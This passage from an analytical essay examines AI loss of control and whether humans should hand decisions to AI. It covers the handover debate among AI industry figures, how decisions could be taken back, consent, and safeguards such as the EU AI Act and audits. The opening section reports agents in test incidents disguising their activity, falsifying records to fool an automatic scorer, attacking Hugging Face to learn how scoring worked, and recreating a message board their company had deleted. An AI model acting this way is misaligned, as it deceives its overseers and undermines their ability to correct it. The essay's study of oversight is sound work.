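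The incidents show agents avoiding oversight, which is part of active loss of control. The British agent disguised its earlier activity, and OpenAI's agents falsified records because they expected an automatic scorer to read them. The strongest sign in these cases that agents might resist correction comes from Scientific American, which reports that OpenAI's agents set up their message board again after the company had deleted it.

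These cases don't show people permanently losing the ability to stop a system. Once AISI's staff noticed the problem, they shut everything down within the hour. In every case, the agents seem to have been trying to complete their assigned task or get credit for it. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked. Uuk and colleagues are concerned with systems that seek power in the way Hinton expects. Agents that exceed their limits to pass a test make that scenario easier to imagine, but nobody has shown that these agents carried an aim of their own from one task to the next. Anthropic adds that in its four cases Claude never coordinated with other agents or tried to hide evidence, and sometimes tried to stop.

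These are also only the incidents people found. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known its agents were hacking Hugging Face, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January case. AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. No evidence could count against the claim that the worst cases are the ones nobody has seen, but companies could help show how much goes unnoticed by planting known violations in their own records and publishing the share their monitoring finds.

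Even excellent monitoring of this kind would detect only unauthorised actions, so it would flag nothing in the licensing office, where the official has signed every decision.

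## Whether to hand decisions over, and whether they could be taken back

Suppose monitoring finds no problems in that office because there are none. The system makes better decisions than the official does, it favours nobody, and she has checked its record herself. Eventually someone will propose no longer requiring her signature. That would hand her decisions over to the system, and in October and November 2026 people in the AI industry argued publicly about whether humanity should hand over decisions on a far larger scale.

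### Saving lives as a reason to hand over

Road safety is the clearest example of the case for handing decisions to AI. If a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and driverless cars would halve that number, 20,000 more people die each year that humans keep driving. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) writes that supporters reason the same way about curing diseases and preventing disasters. They think that once AI demonstrably does these things better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

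The case for handing driving over to AI is hard to rebut, because deaths are easy to count, nearly everyone wants fewer of them, and the passenger still chooses where to go. Someone who wants to keep human drivers has to name a benefit worth 20,000 lives a year, and the pleasure of driving probably isn't worth that many.

"Demonstrably" is a much harder condition to meet for disasters. If a system handles n cases without a serious failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Driverless cars make millions of trips, so n is large. But a country might face only 30 grave international crises in a century, and a system that handled all of them without a serious failure could still have a failure rate of about one in ten. Simulations would add cases, but only of crises that someone had thought of.

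Better predictions alone can't settle how to spend a health budget. Even if a system could predict exactly how many people each treatment would save, someone would still have to decide whether an extra year of life for a child counts for more than one for a pensioner.

Some people would hand over even such questions. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. They could tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how anyone could be sure of its benevolence. Alexander's argument depends almost entirely on the AI being fully aligned, which is as hard to check as whether Hinton's AI mothers would really care.

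### Who wants what

Mills reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also described a company slide from several years ago, made public in a lawsuit, with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

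Nobody knows how common support for handover is. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety support it, and more inside the companies. The estimate is an impression, as Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay.

Amodei rejected the report the same day, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between AI that governs and AI that completes a task. He wrote that handing government over to AI would be "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He compared it with autocracy, which he thinks efficiency could not justify either (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

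According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Anthropic's CEO thinks that letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish is often desirable and will save many lives. But he would consider slowing or stopping some uses, to protect jobs or to limit how far AI develops more powerful AI on its own. Axios stood by its original story.

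Amodei's earlier remarks fit this distinction only partly. In February he told the *New York Times* that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which sounds like a point about tasks such as braking or surgery. But in a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He offered this as only one possibility, and he has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

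In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. Williams doesn't believe the denial, and thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. The quotations show that Amodei would delegate a great deal to AI, but they are weak evidence that he wants it to rule.

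His rivals state their position in almost the same words. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called giving AI control a "terrible idea" a week earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He also said that a cure for cancer would be a terrible sales pitch if people had to lose all control over the future to get it. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Both remarks appear in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

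Amodei complained that some rival executives repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him. The complaint seems fair. Altman and Wang run companies that also build systems to do more work with less supervision, and neither man named in his remark a decision that his company's systems should never make.

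The dispute's best-known phrase comes from Dean Ball's essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which began as a lecture at Harvard in October. The silent consensus is the belief that AI will end up running companies and governments. Dean Ball said that people share this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He despises the consensus, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Dean Ball (not to be confused with the critic Philip Ball) is OpenAI's head of strategic futures, but he published the essay as his own opinion.

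Dean Ball also thinks this view overestimates how fast AI displaces people. He argued that someone who held it five or ten years ago, if told what today's systems can do, would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That is fair evidence about jobs but weaker evidence about decisions, because someone like the licensing official can keep her job while AI makes her decisions. Ball admits that he could be wrong, and that if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go.

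Mowshowitz complains that no one who opposes handover has a workable alternative. The only alternative he considers no worse is not building superintelligent AI at all. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants to use trustworthy AI to monitor other AI and keep it below the level at which it could endanger the world. Even that would require limiting the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set the limit. Mowshowitz may be too quick to treat an unfinished plan as no plan, but "people should stay in control" does state a goal without saying how to achieve it.

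### When tasks add up to government

Amodei's distinction is useful, but it depends on how many tasks there are and who sets the standard. Deciding one business licence is a task. But if a system decided 10,000 licences a year, and no law defined exactly what makes a business "sound", it would in effect set the country's licensing policy. It would then be governing, even though each decision looked like a task.

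AI that builds AI is a harder case because writing code is a task, but some of that code affects how later systems behave. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September, and that each version of Claude speeds up development of the next. Amodei says he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models fully autonomously. The Straits Times points out that he hasn't said how much autonomy would be too much.

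A ministry could draw the distinction in practice by asking who can change the standard. If parliament defines soundness, publishes the definition and can amend it, the system applies a policy that people chose. If the definition exists only in the system's training, people would have to find out what it is before they could amend it.

### Why people might prefer to decide worse

Amodei wrote that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. Taken literally, this is too strong. Most people would accept a small loss of self-government to prevent a plague, and democracies give officials emergency powers for that reason. But the idea that self-government matters apart from its results is familiar. Voters sometimes elect a government that experts could show to be worse than its rival, and hardly anyone concludes that the experts should have chosen.

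Part of the reason people should have a say in the rules they live under is practical. They know things about their own lives that no adviser does, and a government that faces re-election has an incentive to listen to them. A good enough AI might eventually remove this practical reason by knowing people's interests better than they do and caring about them. Even then, someone who lives under rules she had no part in making and can't help change would have a lower standing than whoever makes them, however kind the rules are.

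Teslo objects that in the futures supporters of handover describe, people live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. She can't see what democracy would mean there or when most of humanity agreed to such a future. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, applies the objection to the present. He argues that nobody voted for building machines to replace people, and nobody would, so Amodei can't claim to favour democratic control of AI while he builds them. No electorate voted for the steam engine or the internet either, but their inventors didn't say beforehand that these inventions might kill everyone.

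Defenders of handover can answer that democracies already let unelected people make important decisions. Central banks set interest rates and courts overturn laws, partly because they do these jobs better than a parliament would. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only elected people may make decisions. But a parliament can rewrite a central bank's mandate and appoints new governors when terms end. Both sides could therefore accept a good deal of delegation to AI if people could withdraw it.

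### Whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad

Kulveit and colleagues treat the loss of human influence as a catastrophe, but according to one reply, it need not be. English aristocrats lost power during the Industrial Revolution, but many of them stayed rich, and most other people ended up much better off. AI systems could likewise gain power without making any human poorer. People could live on what they own, as pensioners do, under laws that protect them. Everyone already relies on such laws, since the rest of society could easily overpower any individual. If AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, those interests should count too.

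Others doubted that the law would hold, and asked what people would have to offer once machines did everything better. They also pointed out that AI would probably invest more skilfully. Suppose people own 90 per cent of all capital and earn 5 per cent a year on it, while AI systems own the rest and earn 10 per cent. After a century, people are about 130 times richer, but their share of capital has fallen to 8 per cent. The smaller share doesn't leave them worse off for medicine or computers, because an economy can keep producing more of those. But their share matters more than the amount they own when it comes to political influence and land, which is in limited supply.

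The comparison with aristocrats also omits that a duke who lost his privileges became, like his children, a citizen with the same vote as everyone else, in a society that still needed people like them. Under the reply's proposal, people would have property and legal protection, which is roughly what a well-treated foreigner has. The reply's best point is that if AI systems have interests, keeping all power for humans might look as unjust to later generations as the duke's privileges look now. Nobody knows whether they have interests. Even if they did, that would be a reason to give them some say, but it wouldn't justify leaving people with none.

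### What taking a decision back requires

Much of this disagreement matters less if people can reverse the handover. A ministry that hands over a decision for a trial year risks a year of mistakes, while handing it over permanently requires more confidence than anyone now has. Taking a decision back requires people who still have the skill to make it, another way to get the work done, the legal power to withdraw the system, and some way to notice that it should be withdrawn.

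California had all of these when it suspended the driverless car company Cruise's permits in October 2023. A Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, so it was obvious that something was wrong. A state agency had the power to suspend the permits. The city still had taxis and buses, and millions of people in the region could drive.

Britain's Post Office had a much harder time with Horizon, its accounting software, which reported money missing from branches when none was. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran branches, in cases that relied on Horizon. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the defendants couldn't obtain most of that evidence. Parliament overturned most of the convictions by law in 2024, but the Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025 because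 its attempt to build a replacement had gone badly. It had always had the legal power to stop using the software, but for years it was unwilling to notice the problem, and after that it had no alternative.

Horizon only did the accounts, so the Post Office never lost the skill to run itself. An institution that hands over its decisions may first lose the skill to make them. Suppose a ministry has 200 experienced case officers, a tenth of them leave each year, and it stops hiring because an AI system does the work. It would have 41 left after 15 years and five after 35.

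The time the ministry would need to rebuild depends on how many experienced officers are left to teach. If each can train two new ones in two years, the number triples every two years, ignoring anyone who leaves in the meantime. The ministry would be back to 200 officers within four years if it started with 41, and within eight if it started with five. If none were left, nobody could train new ones. Even a small group of experts is therefore far more valuable than its size suggests, as long as its members keep deciding real cases.

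The ministry could arrange this by keeping a random 5 per cent of its files away from the system. Out of 10,000 files a year, people would decide 500 on their own. If they are right 85 per cent of the time and the system 95 per cent, as in the earlier example, this means about 50 extra errors a year. In return, the ministry keeps its experts in practice and gets decisions to compare with the system's. Someone would see if the businesses that the system licensed began to fail noticeably more often than the ones that people licensed.

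Accepting fifty wrong licences a year to keep staff able to decide seems reasonable, but accepting fifty deaths in a hospital would not be, so hospital staff would have to practise in other ways, as airline pilots do in simulators. The argument about saving lives is strongest here against people who want to keep control, because keeping the ability to decide can also lead to deaths. But it does much less harm than refusing the system altogether, and a ministry can choose how much of that harm to accept.

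The alternative to an AI system can be another AI system. A ministry that can replace one company's system with another's has some bargaining power, and can escape a system that favours its maker. But switching suppliers doesn't make officials any better at judging the new system than they were at judging the old one.

The legal power to take decisions back is usually the easiest kind to keep on paper. It weakens if governments sign long contracts, or let AI systems own property that courts would then have to protect. Kulveit and colleagues would add that a right to withdraw is little use to people who have lost the leverage to insist on it.

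Noticing may be the hardest, because people have to understand enough to see that something is wrong. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. That seems too sweeping, since hardly anyone understands all of finance now. In practice, it matters more whether some people understand each part and have reason to speak up.

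### Whether consent counts if the system shaped it

Suppose the government holds a referendum before handing the system licensing, benefits and planning decisions for good, and 70 per cent of voters approve. If the system wrote the summaries that journalists, parties and voters relied on, it isn't clear what the result shows about public consent.

Consent always reflects some outside influence. Parents, schools and newspapers influence every voter, and nobody thinks this makes elections invalid. But these sources disagree with one another, so a voter who hears a bad argument from one may hear it rebutted by another. The adviser's motives also matter. A patient's consent to an operation counts when the surgeon has explained it. It counts for less if the surgeon earns a fee for each operation, and for hardly anything if the fee influenced which risks he chose to mention.

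People could test a choice by asking whether they would stand by it once they knew how it came about. In the bookshop experiment, about one in seven of those who had first kept their book gave it up after learning that the chatbot had been promoting it, so most of the choices were sound by this test. But the shoppers learned the truth from researchers who had designed the experiment and had no reason to hide it. For voters to apply the test after a referendum, somebody outside the AI system's reach would have to know what its summaries had left out. Telling voters beforehand that an AI wrote the summaries would probably help little, judging by how little the "Sponsored" labels did.

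The timing of the vote is also a problem. People who vote before they depend on the system can refuse it, but they know little about living with it. Ten years later they know much more but may be unable to manage without it, in which case a yes vote is evidence only that they have no choice.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all later use of it. Permanently handing decisions to an AI system raises the same problem, and would also bind people who weren't born when the vote took place. A parliament could avoid this by letting the system's authority lapse every five years unless members voted to renew it, based on evidence that people had gathered without the system's help. Supporters would have to make their case again each time, and opponents would not need a majority to end the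 arrangement. But if a ministry can no longer operate without the system, members will renew it regardless of the evidence.

### How far the present safeguards go

Governments and companies are working on safeguards that include a European law on human oversight, a draft code in which Microsoft asks its models to accept shutdown, outside audits, and measures of how much influence people still have. Most of these help people notice a problem or stop a system. None does much to keep people skilled, and none provides another way to get the work done.

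| | Keeps people skilled | Provides an alternative | Gives the power to withdraw | Helps people notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 14** | Slightly | No | Yes, for some uses | Partly |
| **Microsoft's draft code** | No | No | Yes, if the models follow it | Partly |
| **Outside audits** | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Measures of human influence** | No | No | No | Yes |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, spot signs of malfunction, disregard or reverse its recommendations, and stop it. The article explicitly mentions automation bias. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated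 products such as lifts and toys.

The law gives overseers a power that the licensing official already has and never uses. It exempts military systems, and business licences aren't among the areas listed for its strict rules. Even in the listed areas, a system that only does preparatory work for a decision can avoid those rules if it doesn't materially influence the result. A system that writes summaries looks like a preparatory tool, even when it determines most of what the official decides.

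European judges have dealt with a similar gap in data protection law, which restricts decisions that machines make alone. The German credit agency SCHUFA said that it only calculated scores and that the banks decided who got a loan. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score is the automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. This test is based on effective control over the decision, which Aghion and Tirole call real authority, rather than on who signs it. It would be a good model for laws that reserve decisions to people.

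Microsoft's draft code, published in September 2026, applies to the company's own models. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Failing openly is useful because people notice an unfinished task but may miss a broken rule. That requirement would also have prohibited much of what agents did in the summer's incidents. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development only from 2027. The draft also deals mostly with active loss of control, and its shutdown rule doesn't help a ministry that depends on a model too much to shut it down.

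Outside audits may soon become common. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start before the standards are ready. An auditor who depends on the company for income also has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts until Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

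Auditing the developers would also miss the problem in the ministry, where the system may work perfectly. An auditor there should ask the ministry to switch the system off for a week and carry on without it. Hospitals already practise working without their electronic records, because computers fail. Getting through the week would show that the ministry has the people and procedures to take its decisions back. If it had to switch the system on again early, it would learn that it wasn't ready while it could still hire the people it needed.

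There is less agreement on how to measure the influence that people still have. Mowshowitz writes that the testing company Apollo Research wants governments to require reports on how much the leading AI companies have automated their own work. Such reports would be valuable, but they could easily count the wrong thing. The 90 per cent figure for Claude's share of Anthropic's code measures how much of it Claude typed. It would be the same whether people chose what to build and rejected what they didn't like, or approved nearly everything unread.

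Comparing pairs of officials would better show how much they still decide for themselves. Suppose two officials working without AI disagree on 12 per cent of the same files, two who share an AI adviser disagree on 2 per cent, and two with different advisers disagree on 15 per cent. The decisions would then depend more on the adviser than on the official. Agreement isn't bad in itself, since applicants deserve the same answer whichever official they get. But if the figure for officials who share an adviser fell from 8 per cent to 2 over a few years, the ministry would know that its staff were deciding less and less before they had all lost the ability to decide without the adviser.
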